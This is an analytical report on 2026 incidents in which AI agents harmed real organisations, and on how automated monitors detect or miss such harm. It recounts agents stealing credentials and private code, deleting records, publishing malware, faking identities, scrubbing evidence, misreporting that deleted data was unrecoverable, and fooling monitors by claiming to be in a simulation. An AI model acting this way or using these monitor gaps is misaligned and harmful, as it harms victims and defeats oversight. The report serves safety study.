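OpenAI describes the attack as an outlier that arose from a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. The combination looks less rare in OpenAI's own chronology, which includes two episodes from two months before the attack, both in ordinary training runs that had nothing to do with hacking. On 8 May, an agent that could not complete its task tried to break through the software server to get online. On 12 May, another agent, which was missing a file, posted the first request for help.

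The experts' explanation is weakest for the days after 5 July. OpenAI then did much of what a security team normally does after a compromise, but within two days of the rebuild, agents were back on the internet through previously unknown flaws. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* concludes that the lessons are old but the operator's speed and autonomy are new. Human attackers might have left such a gap unused for months, but the agents used it in less than a weekend. Dan Guido of the security firm Trail of Bits, also in The Next Web, adds that the hard part used to be recognizing a sophisticated attack and may now be picking out the real attack from the noise.

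On the whole, the evidence favors the experts, at least for the attack on Hugging Face. After 19 July, OpenAI removed the software server from its research environment. Nothing in its account suggests it could not have done so on 5 July. Removing the server then would have closed the route the agents took, including the flaws nobody had found yet.

### What outsiders could check

Most of what the public knows about the missed warnings comes from OpenAI. Wijk and colleagues carried out a detailed, independent investigation, but its agreed scope was the agents' behavior, reasoning and cooperation. It did not cover the effectiveness of safeguards, the extent of the breach, OpenAI's own investigation or OpenAI's planned repairs. OpenAI also limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which excludes the sighting in May and the alert of 19 July. The investigators saw only one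 transcript from before the rebuild on 6 July.

Within those limits, the investigators had unusually good access. OpenAI planned a two-day visit, then invited them back twice, for six days in total. It increased the number of transcripts from about 285 to about 1,300, all with the agents' unedited reasoning, and added the contents of the main message board. This let them count the roughly 1,200 agents, 700 attackers, and 70,000 messages and files. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for some hours before the attack began, over 90 percent took part.

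OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the investigators' report. The investigators say that, except where the report notes it, OpenAI removed nothing that mattered to their conclusions. They also acknowledge that some of their drafting and editing decisions were affected by not wanting to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, though they stand by their findings. They could not query the research model or search OpenAI's systems themselves.

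The investigators used AI agents to do most of their reading. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, and people could check only part of it. One agent missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts.

In a third and more worrying error, the AI that summarized the attack did not make clear that an agent had acted deceptively. The agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code, under an innocent-sounding description. When the investigators had a second AI agent review the case, it suggested that the first AI may have made the behavior sound too serious, because other agents on the message board had approved the behavior.

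GPT-5.6 Sol did this reading, and it also powered about 5 percent of the attacking agents. Wijk and colleagues noticed no lies in its analysis, but they are not confident that they would have detected any. Their finding that the agents took little interest in deceiving people is based partly on this reading, and they warn that it may be too charitable.

Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that OpenAI's report omits the exact instructions its researchers gave the agents. The report also does not name the team that saw the message board in May or say whom, if anyone, that team told. Those last two details would best show why the first warning had no effect.

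Public authorities have limited means of finding out why OpenAI's agents were not stopped. In the European Union, providers of the most capable AI models must report serious incidents without undue delay. But The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* notes that this duty begins when a model goes on the market, and OpenAI never released the model that did most of the damage. In the United States, Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI, and 15 states have told the company to preserve its documents. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, wants the law to require companies to publish the records of such agents, showing what the engineers asked for and what the agents did.

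## How long have other harmful actions gone unnoticed?

OpenAI needed almost twelve days to stop its agents after they got online in July 2026. In one of Anthropic's cases, an agent it was testing broke into an outside system in January 2026, and the company did not learn of this until August. The table compares the best-documented cases, including the attack on Hugging Face.

| Case | When it happened | When someone noticed | Who noticed | Harm | Could people undo it? |
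|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit's coding agent deletes a company's production database | July 2025 | Soon after the deletion | The customer | Loss of live business data | Yes, by restoring an earlier state |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 breaks into an outside system | January 2026 | August 2026 | Anthropic, after a first search had missed it | Access to passwords and personal data, altered account settings | Partly |
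| Claude Opus 4.7 attacks a real company | April–July 2026 | 24 July 2026 | Anthropic, in its first search | Theft of credentials and user data, deletion of records | Partly |
| Claude Mythos 5 publishes malicious software | April–July 2026 | Within about an hour (the software), 24 July (the agent) | The software registry, then Anthropic | Malicious code on 15 systems, entry into one company's database | Partly |
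| Anthropic research model breaks into a company's application | April–July 2026 | 24 July 2026 | Anthropic, in its first search | Unauthorized access | Partly |
| OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face | 9–13 July 2026 | By 13 July, then 19 July | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | Theft of credentials and private code | Partly |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 sends police a false tip | 18 July 2026 | 28 September 2026 | Anthropic | None known | Yes, police never acted on it |
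| Agents in a UK government test target an open-source project | 25–28 July 2026 | 28 July 2026 | The institute's security monitoring | None found | Mostly |

"Partly" means that the owners can replace passwords and repair settings but cannot take back data that an agent has already copied.

### Three months unnoticed, one day to find

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, the company began reviewing 141,006 runs of its own hacking tests in which a model might have reached the internet. It stopped all such tests the same day, and by the next day it had found three incidents. They involved six runs, four of them against the same organization. The earliest incidents dated from April, so they had gone unnoticed for at least twelve weeks.

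All three incidents came from test environments built by Irregular, an outside company that Anthropic hires for this work. The models were told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. In two of them, a model that could not reach its fictional target attacked a real organization instead.

The search took a day once somebody started it, so almost none of the delay came from its difficulty. Anthropic writes that real-time monitoring of the test logs would have helped reveal the problem sooner, and that both companies could have reviewed transcripts or network records more thoroughly. They had little reason to look because they believed the environments were sealed. This is a general weakness of relying on a sandbox, since people who believe it works have no motive to check it.

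The transcripts also contained warning signs that a reader would have recognized. In all four runs against the first organization, Opus 4.7 wrote at some point in its reasoning that the target was a real company, but it continued the attack. The research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application before it concluded that the system was real and stopped. It may have stopped by luck. For a fuller assessment published on 9 September, Anthropic restarted the model from points in the same transcript, and it kept attacking in most of the reruns.

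By 30 July Anthropic had reached two of the three victim organizations, and they had not detected anything either. The agents had used basic methods, such as exploiting weak passwords. Until Anthropic contacted the organizations on 27 July, they had no particular reason to change those passwords, and another attacker could have exploited the same weaknesses.

### What the first search missed

The fourth incident, from January, was not among the 141,006 runs. Anthropic had used AI agents to find the relevant transcripts, and the agents missed a set of runs that also had internet access. Staff found this set in August while gathering material for METR's independent investigation of the incidents. Without that investigation, the January break-in might have gone unnoticed for longer.

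The harm in this case is less well documented than in the others. According to a summary by the security site OffSeq, the model retrieved stored passwords, gave itself more privileges, changed account settings and accessed personal data. Anthropic says in its assessment that the model broke in after it was unable to abort its task. If the model had had a working way to quit that also notified a person, the run might have ended and someone might have found the open connection six months earlier.

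Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. Software selected the 9.2 million, about 2 percent, that showed signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed them. The search found all four known incidents again and nothing else of similar or worse severity. That is reassuring about large break-ins, but finding four known cases is a small test of such a large search. AI reviewers can also make the same mistake as the model they review. One of Anthropic's newer monitors, for example, accepted Mythos 5's reasoning that nothing real was at stake.

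The September assessment also changed Anthropic's account of the incidents, which had taken a day to find and another six and a half weeks to understand. In July Anthropic reported that Opus 4.7 had stolen credentials and accessed several hundred rows of data. In September it added that the model had deleted records. It also withdrew its July explanation that the models had attacked real systems because they believed the systems were simulated. It now thinks their reasoning was biased toward that conclusion despite considerable evidence against it.

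### The false police tip

At 11:27 p.m. on 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, claiming to remember seeing someone who matched a description near the scene. Anthropic had still not found this harmful action when it published the results of its large search more than seven weeks later. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) reports, from a police statement, that Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, after 72 days, and told the police nine days later, on 7 October. The police called the delay "unacceptable."

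Either the transcript was outside the large search or the search left it out because it was less serious than a break-in. The task would not have looked dangerous, since the model was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Its instructions ruled out logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out submitting forms.

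The police had not noticed the tip either. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that they looked for it only after Anthropic called, and found it in their records, marked as spam. It had never reached a detective. The police have not explained why it was marked as spam, so it is unclear whether a more convincing tip would have reached one.

The tip is one of several cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). In others, Claude exploited a simple software flaw to run commands on a server, or got around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee. Anthropic judges that all of them had minimal real-world impact and were much less severe than the earlier break-ins. It withheld the names of the organizations, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their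 systems. Withholding the names is reasonable, but it makes it hard for outsiders to find out how long those other actions went unnoticed, whereas the victim in the Philadelphia case published the dates.

### Caught within days

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, noticed its own incident much faster. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking test in which agents had to solve a challenge on a simulated network. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. Between 25 and 28 July, agents in ten of the runs took 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

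In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project on GitHub, a site where programmers share and review code. It created fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer to accept the change, but the maintainer refused.

On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The team running the test began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes, and AISI ended every run within an hour of the alert. But the agents had already been active for up to three days when the alert came.

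The alert also depended on unusual traffic, which arose because the agent happened to use Tor to get around restrictions on GitHub. AISI was using general security monitoring, with nothing designed to follow the test as it ran, so an agent that sent the same malicious code over an ordinary connection might have continued for longer. AISI is now adding monitoring that can flag or block such actions during a test. It has also scanned its past transcripts, around 40,000 of them according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

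AISI had some warning, since its agents first took unauthorized actions four days after OpenAI publicly described what its own agents did during a hacking test. AISI acknowledges that it had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier models and did not revisit that judgment quickly enough.

### Outsiders notice, but only the operator can stop the agent

According to The Record, a GitHub user outside AISI publicly identified the agent's code as malware while the agent was still running. The agent then rewrote its code history to remove the evidence, claimed that the malicious part was an accident, and arranged more fake endorsements. The GitHub user could warn others and the maintainer could refuse the code, but neither could stop the agent. They had no way of knowing that the account belonged to an agent on a British government computer.

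In a test of Mythos 5, a document in a simulated company included instructions for new employees to install a certain package from PyPI, the public registry for Python software. No such package existed, so the model published one under that name containing code that steals credentials. PyPI's security systems removed the package after about an hour. By then, 15 real systems had installed and run it.

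Anthropic later concluded that all 15 probably belonged to security companies, which install new packages in isolated environments to inspect them. This makes the incident less damaging than it first appeared. But one company's scanner leaked its credentials, and Mythos 5 used them to enter that company's live database. Removing the package did not stop the agent, which was preparing a second malicious package when its session ran out of time.

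Anthropic's reconstruction of this run shows how much time a monitor would have had. The model took 1,881 actions. It reached the real internet at about action 30 and had decided to upload the package before action 70. It then spent well over a thousand actions on obstacles, mostly on getting an email address that PyPI would accept, and published the package at around action 1,400. Anthropic's runs in these incidents lasted between roughly 10 and 34 hours, so if the actions came at an even pace, the model published the package about 7 to 25 hours after it first reached the internet.

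Anthropic could therefore have prevented the harm even with a fairly slow response, if it had started at the first sign. PyPI could see the package only once it was public. PyPI's response took at most an hour, which was fast compared with the other cases but still too slow to protect the company whose credentials leaked.

Hugging Face was in a similar position when it locked out OpenAI's agents on 13 July without knowing whose they were. In each of these cases, an outside organization blocked something the agents were doing, but only the company or institute running them could shut them down. A way to trace an agent's actions to its operator would let an outsider who notices first alert someone able to stop the run.

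### Deleted databases and other cases from ordinary use

When an agent deletes a database, the owner tends to notice quickly because something stops working. In July 2025, Replit's agent took only seconds to delete the production database of Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software companies. Lemkin wrote on X at the time that the agent told him the data couldn't be restored. He tried anyway and it worked, but he would have lost the data if he had believed the agent.

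Copying is much harder to notice than deletion, because the original stays where it was and everything keeps working, so the victim has little reason to look. Most of the damage in the long-hidden cases came from copying. Early detection matters most for this kind of harm because nobody can fully undo it.

Harm can also go unnoticed when an agent succeeds at its task. Inside AI Policy's *Harvard’s Schneier Praises UK AISI’s Evaluation of Frontier AI’s Cyber Capabilities* (2026) mentions media reports of an Australian who asked an agent to reserve a place in an early-morning gym class. The agent hacked the gym's booking system and removed another person's reservation. The user had not intended this but got the result they had asked for, so they had no obvious reason to check how the agent had done it. The person who lost the reservation was in the best position to notice, but might well have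 taken it for a booking error.

Some harmful actions only work if the victim notices them. Anthropic (2026) describes an agent running on OpenClaw, a program for operating AI agents. After a maintainer of the software library matplotlib rejected the agent's code, the agent published a personal attack on him to make him reverse the decision.

### How far to trust the list

The table contains only actions that somebody found, so it cannot give a typical delay. Leaving out actions that are still hidden makes delays look shorter than they are, especially for recent months. If an agent did something harmful in November 2026 and it takes as long to surface as the January break-in did, nobody will hear of it until June 2027. The table also omits actions that companies blocked at once, because they had no incident to report, and this makes delays look longer.

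The cases are also not independent of one another. Anthropic began its search because OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face attack, and it found the fourth incident because METR was going to investigate the first three. The cases cluster in the summer of 2026 partly because that is when the searches took place. If OpenAI had kept quiet, the table might well be several rows shorter, even though just as many harmful actions would have taken place.

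Most of the cases come from hacking tests with safeguards switched off, so they are weak evidence of how often agents do harm in everyday use. Anthropic considers such behavior unlikely when nobody has told the model to carry out a cyberattack. AISI sees no clear sign of similar activity outside testing, and AISI (2026) still reported no real-world harm from its own incident in October. The police tip is less consistent with these assessments, since it came from a small model on a task unrelated to hacking.

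The rates per run vary widely. Anthropic's six runs out of 141,006 are about one in 23,500. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions in nine of its 43 runs at AISI, or about one in five.

Much of the difference probably comes from the conditions. Anthropic's total consists of runs in which its first search found that a model could have obtained internet access, whether or not the model had any use for it. The agents had internet access in all of AISI's runs, and in some of them a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it could not solve the challenge without going beyond the intended task. Mythos 5 also misbehaved in some runs where it had the instructions it needed. When Anthropic built a simulated hacking test whose only solution lay outside the permitted systems, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action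 in roughly 80 percent of runs. Two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so about 30 percent of the time.

So the rate can be low on average but high in particular situations, such as a task with no permitted solution and an open route to the internet. Developers create these situations by accident and may not know about them. A monitor that reads a small random sample of transcripts would probably miss them. If Anthropic had read a random 1 percent of the 141,006 runs, it would have had about a 6 percent chance of seeing at least one of the six.

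## What can automated monitors catch, and how soon?

A random 1 percent sample would probably have missed Anthropic's incidents, so developers want monitors to read all or nearly all transcripts. A monitor reads part of an agent's record, applies written instructions on what counts as harmful, and returns a verdict.

What a monitor can catch depends first on what it receives. OpenAI's monitor for its internal coding agents receives everything an agent saw and did, including its chain of thought. Anthropic runs two after-the-fact monitors on its internal use of Claude. One reads only the model's output and the other also reads the prompts, according to a security blog's summary, ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). For hacking tests by outside partners, Anthropic asks in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) for a monitor that covers the model's thinking,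 actions and network activity, and that is given the targets the exercise allows. Network records are a useful check because they show which outside computers an agent reached, regardless of what the agent wrote about it. AISI's alert in July came from network traffic alone.

A monitor's verdict can be a yes or no, or a score. In METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026), the monitor gives each transcript a score from 0 to 1, its estimate of the probability that the transcript deserves a flag. METR gives an agent an ordinary software task and a hidden second task, and tells the monitor only about the ordinary one. METR set the threshold for flagging so that the monitor wrongly flagged 5 percent of the runs that had no hidden task. A lower threshold would flag more harmful runs but also more harmless ones, so recall, the share of harmful runs flagged, means little without the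 false-alarm rate.

An after-the-fact monitor often sends its flags to a second model, which discards false alarms, and then to people. At the end of Anthropic's pipeline, researchers read about 50 runs a week.

Blocking monitors differ in what happens after they refuse an action. In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories) checks each proposed action that no rule already allows. If it denies the action, the agent receives the reason and can try something else. After three denials in a row, the software prompts the user. Anthropic built a stricter classifier for its own test environments in August 2026. When an agent aggressively probes its sandbox, tries to escape or unexpectedly gets internet access, this classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Before August, Anthropic monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but it generally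 reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards.

### The price of checking first

Checking every action before it runs takes time and costs money. The Mythos 5 run that ended in malicious software on PyPI had 1,881 actions. A two-second check on each would have added 63 minutes, or between 3 and 10 percent of a run that lasts 10 to 34 hours. Few people would mind that delay in an overnight job, but a programmer waiting for a small edit might mind an extra two seconds per action.

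The cost of monitoring depends on how much the monitor rereads. Suppose each action adds 500 tokens to the transcript. After 1,000 actions, a monitor that reads the transcript once, after the fact, reads 500,000 tokens. A monitor that rereads the whole transcript before every action reads about 250 million tokens in total (500 + 1,000 + 1,500 and so on up to 500,000), or 500 times as many. Developers can save much of this cost by storing the results of earlier reading. They can also have the monitor check only the riskier actions or read only the latest ones, but then it may miss harm that the skipped material would have revealed.

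SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that a faster version of OpenAI's coding-agent monitor could eventually check actions before agents take them.

Blocking an action also hides what the model would have done next. *Blocking monitors are bad*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that if OpenAI had blocked its agents in July, nobody would have learned that they would attack Hugging Face. The post proposes letting a blocked action play out in a simulation to find out how far the model would have gone. But simulations are hard to interpret. In Anthropic's simulated hacking test, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions only after correctly stating that their surroundings were fake.

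### Coverage and recall

In March 2026 OpenAI reported that its monitor covered 99.9 percent of its internal coding agents' traffic and that more serious cases went to human reviewers within 30 minutes. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, the monitor processed tens of millions of runs in its first five months. About 1,000 conversations set off moderate-severity alerts, many because staff were deliberately testing the system. That is about seven a day, few enough for people to read every one. No conversation set off the highest-level alert, which OpenAI reserves for rare and serious misconduct such as coherent scheming.

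These figures show how much the monitor read. Calculating its recall would also require knowing how many harmful runs it read without flagging. The absence of top-level alerts may mean that no agent did anything so serious, or that the monitor missed it. If recall for such behavior were 20 percent and there were three serious runs, the monitor would miss all three about half the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51).

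OpenAI's best evidence of recall is that the monitor flagged every interaction that employees had independently reported, as well as others they had not. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the AI governance research institute GovAI, argues that this is weak evidence if employees notice only the obvious cases.

The missing 0.1 percent may also matter more than its size suggests. In ten million runs, it would come to about 10,000. OpenAI traces it mostly to custom and local setups, and unusual setups are the most likely to lack normal protections. In one such case at Anthropic, an employee whose AI use the company neither logged nor monitored gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster. Old instructions led the agent to start further agents with permission checks switched off, and one of those deleted a large number of other jobs. ai.rud.is notes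 that the deletion itself revealed the problem. Anthropic thinks the agent made a mistake but cannot confirm this because no monitoring record exists.

The 99.9 percent also refers only to coding work, not to evaluations like the one that led to the Hugging Face attack.

GovAI wants companies to report how many synthetic attacks reach a human reviewer and how long detection takes. A synthetic attack is a transcript that a company constructs to contain the kind of harm it fears. According to GovAI, Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag such transcripts but not how many of the flags pass the later filters. Even complete figures would depend on how realistic the attacks are. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) warns that a planted flaw need not resemble the errors models really make, and instead uses hard physics questions, on which models make errors of their own.

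Anthropic's coverage varied far more than OpenAI's. According to ai.rud.is, one monitor checked every output from common agent software that included extended reasoning. The other checked 25 percent of the impactful actions by common coding agents, 0.2 percent of other internal traffic that involved tools, and 0.02 percent of the rest. The hacking-test incidents were all in the traffic sampled at 0.2 percent. Since August, Anthropic has extended after-the-fact monitoring to most other internal use of frontier agents.

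A company can also be wrong about what its monitors cover. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic ran about 133 million exchanges with outside contractors without the filters that block dangerous biology requests. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the record of what they would have flagged. When Anthropic later searched the stored conversations, it found no evidence of concerning misuse. But it concluded that there was "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us" (quoted in The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*).

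### Monitors on real incidents

Testing monitors on real incidents avoids the problem of unrealistic attacks. In September, Anthropic ran several of its monitors and filters on transcripts of three of its own incidents to see which would have caught them.

| System | Mythos 5 publishes malicious software | Opus 4.7 attacks a company | Research model breaks into an application |
|---|---|---|---|
| New blocking monitors for sandbox escapes | Catch it | Catch it | Catch it |
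| Hacking filters from released models | Block it | Block it | Block it |
| Auto mode | Denies 66% of actions | Denies 55% of actions | Denies 7% of actions |
| After-the-fact monitor | Flags about 1% of actions | Flags about 50% of the attack's actions | Flags the incident |

The perfect results in the top two rows are the least informative. Anthropic built the blocking monitors after the incidents to catch this kind of failure, so the replay shows only that they would stop a repeat. The hacking filters were triggered within the first 7,000 tokens by the instructions, which described an offensive hacking exercise. When applied only to the actions, they flagged more than 40 percent of the turns in each transcript, including many from before the models reached the internet, so they would also have stopped the permitted part of the test. Anthropic leaves both these filters and auto mode out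 of its hacking tests because they flag so much.

Auto mode did badly on the research model for a related reason. The run looked unusually like an ordinary hacking exercise, which auto mode is instructed not to block.

The share of actions denied also differs from the share of harm prevented, because an agent can try again. If auto mode had an independent 66 percent chance of denying each attempt at a step, an agent would have a 71 percent chance of getting through within three tries. The true figure is probably lower, since similar attempts tend to fail for the same reason. In a limited number of reruns, Mythos 5 often responded to a block with a similar action, which auto mode blocked again. Anthropic expects that auto mode would have broadly succeeded in stopping it. Opus 4.7 generally gave up its attack after a block.

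The after-the-fact monitor flagged only about 1 percent of Mythos 5's actions because it accepted the model's repeated claims to be in a simulation and classified the activity as permitted. When Anthropic removed the model's chain of thought, leaving only the instructions, actions and results, the monitor flagged about 50 percent.

With the research model, by contrast, the chain of thought helped the monitor. The monitor flagged that incident only because the model's reasoning described the harm it had caused. The actions and results alone would not have raised a flag, perhaps because they did not make clear that anyone had been harmed. A developer could run the monitor twice, with and without the reasoning, and act on a flag from either reading. That would have caught all three incidents, but it would also take more computing and produce more false alarms. Another of Anthropic's experiments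 also suggests that leaving out the reasoning can help. When fresh copies of Mythos 5 saw each result from the run by itself, they were much more likely to recognize a real system than Mythos 5 had been during the incident.

The replay assumed that the monitor saw every action, but Anthropic sampled this kind of traffic at 0.2 percent. If it drew each action separately, that rate would have selected about four of the 1,881 actions. With a 1 percent flag rate, the chance of at least one flag was about 4 percent. With the 50 percent rate that the monitor achieved without the chain of thought, the chance would have been about 85 percent. Flagging more of the sampled actions could therefore have made detection much more likely in this very long run, though not if Anthropic sampled whole runs instead of single actions.

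### When the flag arrives

A monitor can flag half of an attack and still be too late. Opus 4.7 spent about 1,800 actions on its permitted target before it found the real company at action 1,816. It began downloading all users' email addresses 25 actions later and deleted a user account at about action 1,911. If the transcript's 2,074 actions were evenly spaced over 10 to 34 hours, the download began 7 to 25 minutes after the model found the company, and the deletion came 28 to 93 minutes after it found the company.

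A person who received a flag within 30 minutes and stopped the run at once could probably have prevented the deletion but not the download. A monitor that waited for the session to end would have prevented neither. A blocking monitor had 25 actions in which to stop the model before the download. It would very likely have interfered in time, since auto mode denied more than half of the run's actions.

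In the Mythos 5 incident even a slow response could have come in time, but there the after-the-fact monitor saw almost nothing wrong.

### Rare harm and false alarms

Serious misconduct is rare, so even an accurate monitor's flags are hard to use. Suppose agents complete 10 million runs, of which 10 are harmful. A monitor with 99 percent recall and a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent flags 9.9 of the harmful runs on average. It also flags about 10,000 harmless runs, so only about one flag in a thousand is real. At five minutes each, the false alarms would take one person about 21 working weeks to read.

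Higher recall would barely raise the share of flags that are real, because the monitor already finds nearly all the harmful runs. Half of the flags would be real only if the false-alarm rate fell to one in a million. At METR's rate of 5 percent, the same 10 million runs would produce half a million false alarms. That rate is suitable for an experiment that compares monitors, but in daily use nobody could hire enough people to check that many alarms.

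The usual remedy is to add a second stage. Suppose a slower, more careful model rereads only the flagged runs, keeping 95 percent of the harmful ones and dismissing 99 percent of the harmless ones.

| | Harmful runs | Harmless runs |
|---|---|---|
| All runs | 10 | 9,999,990 |
| After the first monitor | 9.9 | about 10,000 |
| After the second stage | 9.4 | about 100 |

People now have about 109 runs to read instead of 10,000, and nearly one in twelve of those is harmful. The careful model has read only a thousandth of all runs, so it can use far more compute on each. But overall recall has fallen from 99 to 94 percent, because each later stage can miss harmful runs that earlier ones flagged.

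The table is also based on the assumption that the two stages make different mistakes. If an agent's claim that it is in a simulation misleads both stages, the second will dismiss the same harmful runs that the first rated too low. GovAI therefore asks for figures on the whole pipeline, not just the first monitor.

Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts began with a simple scan for signs of internet access, which left 9.2 million for Claude to read. If Claude had a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent, reading every transcript would have produced about 481,000 false alarms, compared with 9,200 for the smaller set. But a scan like this can only find harm that leaves the signs it looks for. If an agent sabotaged files on an isolated machine, the transcript would show no internet access, so the scan would filter it out before Claude could read it.

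Finding the four known incidents again does not show high recall either, because a search that catches only 70 percent of incidents would find all four about a quarter of the time.

### Harms that are easy and hard to catch

Monitors are best at catching a single, plainly harmful action in a short transcript, such as a command that sends a user's data to an unknown server. The same command becomes harder to find as the transcript grows. *Classifier Context Rot* tested three frontier models of early 2026 (Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1) as monitors, with instructions similar to those Anthropic uses. With 800,000 tokens of harmless work in front of a transcript in which an agent disables a firewall, the models missed the harmful actions 2 to 30 times as often as they did without it. In one test with harmless material on both sides, a model caught only 5 percent of the harmful actions when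 it answered without reasoning, but did much better with reasoning switched on.

Transcripts of coding agents often exceed 500,000 tokens, while earlier tests of monitors rarely went beyond 100,000. METR's ordinary tasks, for example, would take a person between two minutes and four hours. Monitors therefore probably have lower recall on agents that work for days than these tests suggest. Checking at several points during the run helps because the monitor reads a harmful action while it is still recent, and flags it sooner. Reminding the monitor after each action what to look for helped it catch blatant attacks but not subtler ones.

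Slow chains of small steps are probably even harder to catch. *Classifier Context Rot* covered only attacks that take up a short stretch of the transcript. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that works on risks from AI, describes how an agent with legitimate access could collect data, passwords and influence through steps that are each permitted. A monitor that judges one action at a time would have nothing to flag. One that reads the whole transcript might detect the pattern, but monitors do worse on long transcripts.

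When harmful activity is spread over many agents or accounts, even a full transcript from one of them may show only a harmless part. ai.rud.is reports that Anthropic has seen intruders use stolen accounts to attack the accounts' owners, and that it caught several of these attacks only by comparing many requests over time. The company therefore wants to keep data from its most capable models for 30 days, but some customers pay not to have their data stored. Comparing requests also detects attacks late, because several requests must go through before there is a pattern to find.

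OpenAI's agents in July were an easier case for monitors than one might expect from their number. Many wrote openly about the attack, so a monitor that read one transcript at a time could have caught them.

Monitors have the most trouble with harmful behavior that looks permitted, because catching more of it usually means stopping legitimate work. *Six results from building agent containment* describes a monitor that blocked 50.0 percent of harmful sessions and 48.8 percent of comparable harmless ones. Most of what it caught came from rules that flagged things like commands run with administrator rights, which are also used by anyone who maintains a computer. Without those rules, the monitor blocked 4.7 percent of the harmless sessions but only 9.1 percent of the harmful ones.

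In cases like these, the monitor needs information about what the agent is allowed to do, because the actions alone may not reveal it. Scanning a company's network is the same action whether or not the company agreed to it. With a list of permitted targets, simple software can check whether the agent's target is on it. Such a list would have helped with Opus 4.7, which identified its target as a real company but treated the company as part of the exercise. Anthropic now asks its partners to give both the model and the monitor a list of permitted targets.

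### Is the chain of thought still informative?

Much of what monitors catch depends on agents writing down what they are doing, which looked dependable in October 2025. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) measured whether a person can follow a model's reasoning and whether the reasoning contains everything needed to reach the answer. They found that several frontier models did well on hard problems, but they tested how models reason by default, not when they have something to hide.

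By the autumn of 2026, models' written reasoning had become harder to monitor, according to statements from three developers collected in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026). OpenAI reported a substantial decrease in monitorability for GPT-6 Astra, which can also do many more tasks without written reasoning. Anthropic raised similar concerns, especially about its Mythos models. Google DeepMind called Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than its earlier models but still found its reasoning legible and informative.

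*Astra Is Hard to Monitor* quotes OpenAI as saying that lower monitorability means the chain of thought contains less incriminating information about the model's misbehavior. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes a finding that Astra scored significantly below GPT-5.6 Sol at most output lengths, even when the monitor had the full context, so longer reasoning does not make up for the loss.

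Some newer models are also better than their predecessors at avoiding such monitors in tests. OpenAI says its findings on this come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. It also says that Astra breaks security and safety restrictions less often overall than GPT-5.6 Sol. Better behavior can make up for weaker monitoring, but not always. If a new model misbehaved half as often but its monitor missed three times the share of cases, undetected cases would rise by half.

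A model can also leave something out of its reasoning without being told to hide it. *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* (Duzan and Cooper Stickland, 2026) tested seven models on everyday choices, rating tasks, hard exam questions and programming jobs, then repeated each task with an irrelevant detail that pushed the model toward a different answer. For example, a user booking a flight might remark that people had criticized one airline's labor practices. The detail was a casual aside in one version, while in the other the user ordered the model to act on it and conceal that it had done so.

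When the order changed a model's answer, the monitor detected the influence in 60 to 94 percent of cases, because models tended to mention the order in their reasoning. When the casual aside changed the answer, detection was 41 to 46 percentage points lower in two of the four kinds of task and 11 points lower in a third. The monitor's task was easy because it was told exactly which detail to look for. A developer might have good reasons to tell a model to concentrate on practical factors, but in the everyday choices such instructions cut detection from 16 to 5 percent while the detail still influenced the answers.

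These were slight biases in models from 2025, very different from an attack on a company. An agent that breaks into a network has to plan many steps, and planning tends to leave traces. When the researchers rewrote the detail so that a model had to combine several facts to act on it, detection in the everyday choices rose from 12 to 51 percent. But most tests of monitors use explicit orders to misbehave, and nobody gave such orders to the agents that attacked real companies in 2026. Those tests may therefore overstate the share of such incidents that monitors would catch.

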